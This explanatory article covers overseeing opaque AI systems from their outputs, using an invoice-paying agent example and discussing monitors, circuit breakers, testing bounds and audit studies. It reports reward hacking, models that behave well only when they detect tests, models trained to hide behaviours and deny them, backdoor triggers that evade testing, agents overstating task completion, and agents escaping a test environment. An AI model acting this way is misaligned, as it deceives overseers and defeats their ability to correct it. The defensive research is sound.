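# Monitoring, reward validation and circuit breakers for AI systems known only by their outputs

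## An AI system known only by its outputs

An AI system is opaque if nobody can predict its behaviour from an understanding of its internal workings. People learn what it does by watching its outputs, such as the text it writes, the code it runs and the payments it makes. Large language models are opaque in this sense, and so are the agents that developers build on them. Managers, auditors and regulators who are responsible for such a system have to govern it mostly from outside. Three mechanisms can help. A monitor inspects the outputs and raises alarms. In reward validation, experts compare the score that developers used in training with their own judgement. A circuit breaker halts the system when a measurement crosses a limit.

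### Why a network can be opaque to its makers

An engineer who writes ordinary payment software decides each rule in it and can later point to the line of code that approved a given invoice. The developers of a language model instead set up a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (weights) that together turn an input into an output. A training process then repeatedly adjusts the weights towards values that give better-scoring outputs. This gives the developers a working network but no explanation of how it works. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the strategies a model learns this way as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The developers can read every weight, but the weights alone don't explain how the network produces its outputs. According to *Automation Without Understanding*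 (2026), there is also no systematic mathematical account yet of how large networks form concepts, or of which kinds of reasoning will appear at a given size.

Asking an AI system how it reached an answer only produces another output, which may not describe what the system did. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it wrongly said that it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

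### Three kinds of opacity

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguished opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by a lack of technical training, and by the nature and scale of machine learning itself. An overseer can hire people with technical training, so a slightly different division is more useful here: nobody understands the internals, the developer will not let the overseer see them, or researchers can read some of them but not dependably. All three conditions can hold for the same system. The arithmetic example has already shown how little a developer may know by default, but the other two conditions need more explanation.

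Outside overseers often have only query access, also called black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not see weights or internal activity. Sometimes they have even less. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. More routine assessments rest mostly on public information and public products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Deeper access can expose trade secrets and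 personal data, so companies have real reasons to limit it.

How much an overseer loses by seeing only outputs depends on what the overseer wants to know. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks, which they call probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, seeing the internals added little, because the gap is calculated from outputs. When the task was to detect whether a developer had secretly swapped in the model's answer to a different question, probes that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however much data they had. When the task was to spot lies told by language models, a large supply of outputs nearly made up for the missing access. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation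 of lies from honest replies, probes with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's inner layers averaged 0.90, while probes with 100 transcripts and a view of one inner layer averaged 0.92.

In the third kind of opacity, the internals are visible but can still mislead. The same lie-detecting probes, given every inner layer and all the data, scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on kinds absent from their training. Newer tools extract more information but have similar problems. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a network's intermediate numbers, its activations, into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the pair is trained to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals. Anthropic tested the tool on a model it had trained to have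 a hidden motive. An auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with under 3% without it, so most attempts still failed. The sentences sometimes contain invented details, and producing them takes too much computation to monitor a model throughout its training.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from a network's own neurons can be as compact as those built from units that researchers had been extracting with special tools. But researchers who find a meaningful part of a network may still not know what changing it will do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview for lay readers, recounts how Anthropic suppressed the internal features for "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" in a model that had been taking overly aggressive actions. The model became more aggressive,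 apparently because it had been using those features to hold back. Outsiders often cannot apply such tools at all, because the most powerful models are often proprietary, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out. A partly readable system can give an overseer useful leads, but it is still too opaque to provide a guarantee.

### Reward, monitor and breaker

The true objective is what the people responsible for a system want from it. Training cannot use that directly, so it uses a number, the reward, and pushes the system to raise it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper for policymakers, gives the example of a recommendation system whose reward is the time people spend on a site. Those people presumably came for something they would find worthwhile, and time on the site is only a loose measure of that.

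A reward is misspecified if it ranks some outputs differently from the true objective. This may do no harm for a long time if the system seldom produces those outputs. When it does produce them, the result is reward hacking, in which the system raises its reward in ways that do not serve the true objective or that damage it. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows that misspecification can begin with an innocent mistake. Someone who translates "drive safely" into "always give way" may get a car that never turns at a busy junction. The paper lists how to measure whether a technical objective matches the goal behind it as an open problem for most uses of AI. Reward validation tries to measure this by testing the reward against an independent standard, here the judgement of experts.

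A monitor is a person, a rule or another model that inspects a running system's outputs and raises alarms. Shen and colleagues consider monitoring fairly easy once someone has chosen what to measure. Choosing is harder because every method of detecting abnormal behaviour needs some prior statement of what counts as abnormal. They also worry about harms that build up while the system keeps scoring well on its reward, such as when a self-driving car has not yet hit a pedestrian but leaves pedestrians a little less room each month.

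A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that limits or halts a system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, together with a rule for restarting it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses if its confidence falls below 85% or its error rate rises above 2%. AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a technique that interrupts harmful activity inside a model as it generates text, but someone who has only the outputs cannot use it because it requires access to the model's internals. With a kill switch, an authorised person or body orders the stop. Either way, the system should end up in a safe state, a condition chosen so that stopping does no further harm, and getting it there can take some engineering.

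These parts form a loop. The reward shapes the system during training, the monitor measures the system's resulting behaviour, and the breaker acts on those measurements. Experts check both the reward and the monitor, and their corrections can go into the next round of training. An error in one part can affect the others. If a bad reward produces bad behaviour and a badly chosen monitor fails to detect it, the breaker will not be triggered.

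### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each incoming invoice and decides whether to pay or hold it. It makes 10,000 payments a day, ten of which are wrong. The company trained the agent with a reward of one point for every invoice cleared without complaint. The company's accountants are the experts who can say whether a payment was right.

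The reward discourages some mistakes, since suppliers complain when a payment is late or short and staff complain when one lands in the wrong account, but it can encourage the agent to pay the same invoice twice. Suppose a supplier sends a second copy of an invoice under a slightly different reference number. If the agent holds the second copy, it earns nothing, and the supplier may chase the money. If the agent pays, it earns its point, because the supplier has little reason to object to being paid twice and the company's own staff may never notice.

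Suppose all ten of the day's wrong payments are duplicates of this sort and nobody complains about them. The agent scores 10,000. A more careful agent that pays the other 9,990 invoices and holds these ten scores 9,990. Any accountant would prefer the more careful agent, but it receives the lower reward. Whether so small a difference would teach an agent to pay duplicates depends on the training, but any effect would be in that direction.

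A penalty for complaints does little to discourage duplicate payments if few of them draw complaints. Suppose a complaint costs the agent *c* points, a payment without a complaint earns one point, holding an invoice earns zero, and someone complains about a paid duplicate with probability *q*. Paying the duplicate then earns (1 − *q*) − *cq* on average, which is positive when *q* is below 1/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of nine points, paying remains the better choice until at least one duplicate in ten draws a complaint. The company can raise the penalty, but if *q* is close to zero because nobody is checking, almost no penalty is large enough. The agent may pay duplicates under this reward without intending to cheat anyone.

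Duplicate payments are an ordinary problem in accounts departments. Audit Scotland (2026) reported £1.1 million of them from a two-year exercise against fraud and error across public bodies. AI agents make them too. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models real money and 80 purchasing tasks each. The sellers were simulated, and some were dishonest. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. Duplicate payment was the main cause of 55 failures, and paying more than the listed price was the main cause of another 55. Sellers asked 108 times for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, and agents paid 52 times.

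Those figures come from planted traps and tiny sums, and the company behind the benchmark also runs the service the models worked through, so they are weak evidence of how often duplicates would get through in a real accounts department. The differences between models are more informative. Three of the 12 made no payment or budget errors, so the best agents can avoid paying twice. The results don't show whether an agent would still do so after training on a reward that doesn't detect duplicates.

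A plausible score can rank agents wrongly. In one pair of runs, a seller asked two agents to pay again for the same company filing. One refused, bought the document elsewhere for a cent, and finished the task having spent 2.2 cents. The other paid the repeat charge of a tenth of a cent and spent 1.3 cents in total. Chen and colleagues failed the second agent for the duplicate payment, but a reward for low spending would have ranked it above the other.

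Accountants can check whether the invoice agent has paid a duplicate by looking at the ledger, without access to the agent's internals. They need the internals only for harder questions, such as why the agent made a payment or what it would do with a new kind of invoice, which tests of its outputs can answer only in part. Even checking against the ledger takes some care. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working AI agents, includes a task in which the agent screens supplier invoices and flags those that a human should review. It treats missing a fault as the more serious error, so part of the score is recall, the share of faulty invoices that the agent flags. It also gives the builder no examples of several types of fault, so the builder has to find out from the customer what else might be wrong.

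### Writing down what the system optimises

In an early proposal for catching such problems, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) asked designers to keep a living document on each system that learns from feedback, recording what it optimises and why. A Reward Report's six sections cover the system's basic details, the intent of the optimisation, its effects on institutions and other people, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance.

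The section on intent matters most here. In it, the designers list the metrics that make up the reward. They then list oversight metrics, which they watch but leave out of the reward, and explain why. Finally, they list known failure modes, including past cases of reward hacking in the same field. For the invoice agent, "cleared without complaint" would go in the first list. The second might include the number of payments that match an earlier one in supplier, amount and date. There is good reason to keep that count out of the reward, because it would stop being an independent check once training optimized for it. Duplicates that draw no complaint would appear under known failures if somebody had thought of them.

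The maintenance section adds a schedule for revisiting the report, a log of changes, and triggers for an early review, such as a metric moving outside a safe range. Gilbert and colleagues applied the format to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. This raised questions that a description of the model alone would have missed, including which outputs would compel the designers to take it offline and who could veto its operation. The earlier white paper by Gilbert and colleagues called for such reports to become part of external oversight wherever safety is at stake.

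A Reward Report makes it harder for a company to be vague about what its system is for, and it gives outsiders something to check even without access to the network, but someone still has to do the checking. The designers write the report, so it will omit any flaw they have overlooked. When a trigger calls for a review of the report, the agent keeps paying invoices in the meantime.

For outputs alone to suffice, the monitor would have to find most of the ten wrong payments among 10,000 without flagging more good ones than the accountants can check. The accountants would have to agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard, and to judge the kinds of payment that further training will make common as well as those the agent makes today. The breaker would have to trip on a quantity that changes while the company can still recover the money, and the agent would have to stay stopped.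 The mechanisms would also need different blind spots. If the company's monitor counts complaints, it misses the same duplicate payments as the reward, and so does any breaker that relies on that monitor.

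## What can be learned from outputs alone

### How many tests a rare fault needs

Before the company lets the invoice agent spend real money, it can run the agent on test invoices and have its accountants check the results. The number of invoices it needs depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose the fault appears on any one payment with probability ε, independently of the other payments. A single test misses it with probability 1 − ε, and *m* tests in a row all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Because 1 − ε is never larger than exp(−ε), the chance of missing the fault every time is at most exp(−εm). If the company will accept a chance η of never seeing the fault, it can set exp(−εm) equal to η and solve for the number of tests:

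m = ln(1/η) / ε

For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the company needs about 3/ε tests. The earlier example had ten wrong payments in 10,000, a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 tests to detect. A fault on 1 payment in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. It would be risky to run only 10,000 tests for that fault, because they would reveal one instance on average but none about 37% of the time.

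If the company tests 30,000 payments and finds no fault, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000. The agent makes 10,000 payments a day, so a rate just under that limit would still mean about one wrong payment a day.

An accountant also has to check the tests. At two minutes each, 30,000 payments would take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. The formula also assumes that the accountant notices every duplicate. If accountants notice only half of them, they need twice as many tests.

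Measuring how often a fault happens takes far more data than seeing it once. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the rates of behaviours such as swearing or slipping into Chinese characters to within about 5%, which takes around 500 examples of each. To get that many examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses, they sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts. This was practical only because the model was very small, the responses were short and a simple text search could label them.

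The researchers built this collection to test shortcuts for producing many examples of the rare behaviour with little computation. The examples also had to resemble those the model produces when left alone, and no method they tried met both requirements. Prompting the model towards the behaviour took little computation, but the examples were unrepresentative and extra computation hardly improved them. Fine-tuning (further training) on genuine examples eventually gave better results, after about a million runs of the model, but the researchers first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling. Fine-tuning also requires control of the weights, so an overseer with only query access is left with prompting, which can show that a behaviour exists but gives a distorted picture of its usual form.

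Evaluators can also extrapolate from near misses. A model may refuse a dangerous question nearly every time and still answer it once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would answer each test question. As the number of questions grows, the highest of these probabilities, *p*, tends to rise in a regular way. Plotting −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of questions gives a nearly straight line. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to a much larger number of questions.

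In forecasts about misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the risk across 90,000, and 86% of the predictions fell within a factor of ten of the true value. These predictions are rough, but without the method, a company with 900 clean tests could conclude only that the fault rate was below about 1 in 300. In most of the experiments, however, the researchers read the probability of particular words directly from the model. Someone who sees only text would have to estimate that probability by asking the same question repeatedly. The researchers also assumed that the test questions and the real ones were drawn from the same distribution.

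### When tests do not resemble use

That last assumption often fails. A carmaker may test a self-driving car on roads where it rarely snows and then sell it to someone who drives in snow all winter. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this example to introduce the general problem of a system that behaves badly only under some condition. The condition holds for a small share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in use. On all other inputs, the system's outputs are identical to those of a safe system.

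For the invoice agent, the condition might be that the supplier has just changed its billing software. Suppose this is true of 1 test invoice in 100,000, and the agent pays every such invoice wrongly and every other invoice correctly. After the launch, several large suppliers change their software at once, so the condition holds for 1 invoice in 20 and the agent makes 500 wrong payments a day.

Srivastava's first result concerns passive testing, in which the evaluator takes test inputs as they come. The proof compares the faulty agent with a safe one:

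1. On a single test, the two agents can differ only if the invoice meets the condition, which happens with probability at most ε.
2. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the *m* test invoices meets the condition, and the two agents leave identical records.
3. Given identical records, the company has to make the same estimate for both agents. But their true risks differ by at least δL, where L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't.
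4. A single estimate cannot be close to two distant values, so it must be well off for at least one of the agents.

Allowing some slack, Srivastava shows that the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for one of the two agents, however the evaluator turns test results into an estimate. In the example, δ is 0.05 and L is 1. With 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905 and the bound is about 0.0113, so the company's estimate of wrong payments would be off by at least 113 a day on average for one of the agents. With 300,000 tests, the bound falls to about six a day.

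Running more tests is an inefficient way to solve this problem because the company has to choose its test invoices before the suppliers change their software. If it could draw them from the period after the change, 60 would give a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the fault.

AI developers can partly predict how a new model will behave after release by replaying recent conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

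When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For types involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, the researchers could also compare the replays with a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. The replays' frequency estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results for only one release. For that release, the replays did not clearly beat a guess that nothing would change, mainly because many of the rates had hardly changed. One prediction was 21 times too low, for a form of reward hacking in which the model used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences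 between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce.

A model may recognise an ordinary test and behave better than usual, but replayed conversations are harder to distinguish from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested fits Srivastava's description exactly, because it behaves badly only when a conversation does not look like a test, which is almost never the case during testing and nearly always the case afterwards.

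But replaying old conversations can still miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the rarest behaviour the method could be expected to measure. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing among a million replays. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked.

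Outsiders are also limited because developers keep their users' conversations private. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Estimates with that error are still useful to an auditor who can't see the developer's logs. The result covers only chat, and nobody has yet shown that public data would work as well for agents that use tools.

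### Choosing the next question

An auditor can choose which inputs to test. If the invoice agent makes an odd decision about one Belgian invoice, the auditor can try 50 more Belgian invoices. Srivastava's second result is about this kind of adaptive testing, in which each input may depend on all the earlier outputs.

The proof uses a family of faulty systems whose triggers are chosen at random, independently for each possible input. The auditor therefore learns nothing about other inputs from finding that one is harmless. Each new question has a chance ε of hitting a trigger, however the auditor chooses it, so the chance of at least one hit in *m* questions is at most mε. The worst-case expected error is therefore at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

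This formula contains ε where the first one contained δ, which makes a large difference. With ε at 1 in 100,000, L at 1 and 10,000 questions, the bound is about 0.000002, or one payment every six weeks. The difference arises because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as they are in testing. So clever questioning cannot speed up the search for scattered triggers, but the company would not be badly wrong about its risk. Readers could easily think the paper's abstract claims more than this.

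Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a case where adaptive testing also has a large error. Some functions appear easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. A system could in principle misbehave only on inputs containing a trigger that nobody can construct without such a key. A tester without the key would almost never come across a trigger, while someone with the key could put one into every input the system receives in use. No evaluator with realistic computing power could distinguish this system from a safe one by querying it.

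This result depends on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption, and on the evaluator having no other way to compute the function. It models deliberate sabotage, since ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident. It also concerns testing before release. Once somebody uses the key, a live monitor can inspect the bad outputs.

Would access to the internals help? Srivastava's last result assumes a probe that reads the network and reports, with some errors, whether the condition for bad behaviour holds. Its quality γ is the share of cases in which it correctly reports the condition, plus the share in which it correctly reports its absence, minus 1. To estimate the risk in use to within *t*, with a chance η of failing, it is enough to have

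m = 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²t²)

samples from use, and as many from testing. The rarity of the trigger in testing has dropped out of the formula. If the probe is right 90% of the time in both cases, γ is 0.8, and estimating the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples of each kind.

However, most of the improvement comes from having outputs sampled during use. An evaluator who had these and could tell good outputs from bad would not need a probe, since by the standard inequality used in the proof, about 740 outputs would give the same precision. A probe is useful when people cannot easily judge the outputs, but the evaluator must still measure its accuracy on a condition that hardly ever occurs in testing. The lie-detecting probes described earlier lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

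All of the lower bounds are worst-case results. They show that some systems would defeat any evaluator who has only outputs from testing, but Srivastava states that they don't imply that typical trained models are like this. The bounds depend mainly on the assumption that a faulty system gives no sign of its fault outside the triggering inputs, and real systems often do give some sign.

### What audits have found

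The best way to test audits on real models is to plant a fault, hide it from the auditor and see whether the auditor finds it. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used the records of a large clinical trial to train eight models, of four kinds, to predict either whether stroke patients would die within six months or whether they would be dead or dependent at six months. They then made three faulty copies of each, which brought the total to 32 models, 24 of them faulty. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden step in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

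The auditor was another AI model, GPT-6 Astra. It could send the audited model any patient descriptions and see only the predictions that came back. It audited each model three times, typically in about 16 minutes. The researchers did not tell it which models had planted flaws, and they fixed the rules for judging its answers before the first audit.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the faulty models, and listed it first in 68 of those 69. All three misses were on the model with the smallest of the reversed effects. The three audits of each model always had the same result, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

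The rest of the list was much less useful. The auditor reported 1,089 checkable problems across all 32 models. The researchers had expected no more than 10% to fail the check they specified in advance, but 60% did. Liu and Yang attribute this to the check and the reports measuring different things. The check looked at a model's average behaviour and ignored effects below a fixed size, equivalent to moving a patient's predicted risk from 50% to about 56%. Most of the reports described what the model did at a single cut-off or for one sort of patient.

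The researchers re-examined the 655 failed reports and found that 412 described real effects that were too small to pass. Another 79 were true of at least 5% of patients. They could not find the remaining 164, or 15% of all the checkable reports, in the model. They chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown deserves less weight than the main finding. Even if this breakdown is right, a hospital would receive a long list of mostly trivial problems, and the list was longer for the sound models than for the faulty ones (17 items on average against 10). The hospital can at least use a program to check each item with further queries, without any new patient data.

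A conventional script found all 24 flaws. The people who wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, so the comparison was uneven. But the instructions to GPT-6 Astra had also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well such an auditor would detect a kind that its instructions didn't mention.

In a harder test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They taught some models the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, then trained all of them not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded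 if any guess was right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used text completion: a second AI model wrote many varied openings of a text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Two other tools that also generated many varied prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

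All three of these tools beat every tool that read the models' internals, but this does not show that the internals contain less information. On the easier models, tools that read internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use what these tools revealed. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests. A tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

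The 58.0% figure is an average over very different models. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future system with a fault of its own would resemble. A more capable investigator might do better, but ten guesses is already generous. The best tool also needs a kind of access that a public chat product may not offer.

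### Why the experiments and the bounds don't conflict

Srivastava has proved that auditors can fail however they choose their questions, but the proof concerns systems very different from the stroke models, in which an auditor could find nearly every flaw. A stroke model takes 25 inputs, and 21 of them are yes-or-no facts about the patient. An auditor can change these one at a time and see exactly how the prediction changes, and there are then only 210 pairs to try. Most of the planted flaws were also broad. All but one changed the predictions for at least 6% of patients, and the broadest changed them for 96%.

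The exception affected unconscious patients, about 1% of the total. Someone drawing patients at random would need about 300 to be 95% sure of including one. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in all three audits because "unconscious" was a listed input, which the model could set to yes.

A language model has no such list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 words, and even if only a minute fraction make sense, no auditor can try them all. This hardly matters for a fault that appears in most conversations, as flattery does, but to find a fault with a narrow trigger, the auditor needs a clue about where to look.

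A model's outputs sometimes hint at what triggers a hidden behaviour. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, one such behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The invented users were signs of the fault that appeared outside the triggering condition, which Srivastava's assumptions rule out.

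Auditors cannot count on such leaks. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that query-based audits missed narrowly triggered behaviour when the auditors had no inside knowledge of it.

An audit is much better at showing that a system has a fault than that it has none. If an auditor reports that a company's invoice agent pays duplicates from suppliers with new billing software, the company can confirm it in an afternoon. If the auditor finds no faults, the company has learned that the agent probably has no broad fault of the kinds the auditor looked for.

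### How much confidence testing can justify

Aviation engineers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. Critical systems on commercial aircraft must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why nobody could demonstrate this by testing. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50–50. Reaching even that level of confidence in an aircraft system would take a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

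The invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a day, or 3.65 million a year. By the same rule, the company would have to watch it make 3.65 million test payments without a mistake before testing alone could justify even odds of a year without a wrong payment.

Aircraft can be certified because engineers know more about them than test results show. They identify what could go wrong, design the system to prevent it, and explain why they believe each part will work as intended. If this work makes them 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, then *n* hours without failure are enough to expect about 10*n* more. They also don't need to be confident in the system's whole lifetime on the first day. Testing it for 10,000 hours might be enough to support the first 100,000 hours of use, and experience from the first year can then support the second.

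Developers of neural networks cannot use this argument, because it starts from an understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that designers place as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler, verifiable parts called guards. For example, an AI system may fly an unmanned aircraft in any way, as long as a conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays within a permitted area and takes over if it doesn't. The safety case then depends mainly on the guard, which engineers can analyse in the traditional way.

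Another proposal is to use several layers of defence, as in a nuclear power plant. The plant's ordinary control system keeps it running efficiently and safely. If the plant begins to drift out of its safe range, a second system brings it back, and if that fails, a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard. The other two make shutdowns rare, which is useful because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

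This works best where a guard can check the facts without AI. A self-driving car is difficult to protect in this way, because a guard that checks whether the road is clear has to recognise pedestrians, which itself takes a neural network. A simple emergency brake avoids that dependence but misses many dangers and may stop the car abruptly when it doesn't need to. The invoice agent is easier to protect. An ordinary program that a programmer can read line by line can compare each proposed payment with the ledger and hold any that matches an earlier one in supplier, amount and date.

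The layers' failure rates can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. If the agent lets through 1 duplicate in 100 and the program also misses 1 in 100, then together they would miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to confirm independence, nor any strong reason to believe it. Hard cases tend to be hard for every layer. For example, a supplier who reissues an invoice with a new date and a slightly different total may get past both the agent and the program.

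## How a monitor turns outputs into alarms

A program that checks each proposed payment against the ledger for duplicates is a simple monitor. Any monitor needs a record of what the agent did, a way to score that record, a threshold at which the score triggers an alarm, and someone to receive the alarm. A weakness in any of these can let a duplicate payment through.

### One payment, step by step

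Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay a paper supplier £2,000 for invoice 4417, but the company has already paid for the same delivery under invoice 4402. The monitor needs a record of this proposal from the payment system, because the agent's own summary might read "invoice checked, supplier approved", which could be true of a duplicate.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gives an example of how little an agent's final report can reveal. In one scripted run, an agent made honest mistakes but overstated its accuracy in its report. In another, the agent gamed its score but its report was literally true. A monitor that read only the two reports would have had little chance of identifying the run in which the agent gamed its score. Kezendirane's test environment therefore logged every action in a place the agent could not edit.

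The monitor then turns the record into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Invoice 4417 might get 0.7 because the supplier and the amount match an earlier payment but the reference and the date do not. If the threshold is 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, it would catch more duplicates but also flag more good payments.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If an accountant's check costs £1 and a missed duplicate costs £500 on average, a check is worth making whenever the chance of a duplicate is above 1 in 500. This calculation only works if the monitor's scores are true probabilities. Many monitors' scores aren't, and a score of 0.7 may mean only that an output is more suspicious than one scored 0.6.

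Finally, the alarm has to reach someone who can act on it. If the monitor runs before the payment, an alarm can hold the money while an accountant checks, but a false alarm delays an honest supplier's payment. If it runs afterwards, good payments go out on time but the company has to recover the bad ones. In either case, an alarm is only a reason to investigate. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The company can also add up alarms over days or weeks, and many circuit breakers trip based on such totals.

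### Rules, statistical checks and AI models

A fixed rule scores a payment with the least computation. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can find out why it fired. It also doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that checking one safety condition can be much easier than doing the task. For example, a network policy can block internet access without interpreting the agent's plan. But a rule that matches supplier, amount and date will pass invoice 4417, because its date is new.

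A statistical check compares each output with the usual pattern. If the paper supplier sends one bill a month for about £2,000, a bill for £9,000 stands out. Invoice 4417 is for a normal amount, but a check on the number of bills per month would flag it. Someone therefore has to choose which quantity to check. The usual pattern comes from the agent's past behaviour, so if the agent has paid duplicates since its first week, the check treats duplicates as normal.

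An AI model can read the invoice, the emails and the ledger together and may work out that 4417 and 4402 describe the same delivery. It can also flag problems that nobody thought to list. But it costs more to run and can do the job poorly. Kezendirane cites a study by Advani of agents that said they had finished a task when they hadn't. On one set of tasks, no AI judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and simple statistical classifiers did better. The judges had relied on signs such as a confident closing message. Kezendirane also cites a study by Martin and Roger, in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless activity.

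Kezendirane's own experiment compared a rule with AI monitors on a task similar to paying invoices. A small AI agent had to match four orders with their delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, so it could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. If it did the work but got some quantities wrong and marked everything complete, it would fail honestly with the same inflated score. To label each run, Kezendirane replayed it in a fresh copy of the environment, looked for either kind of cheating, and recalculated the score with the cheating undone.

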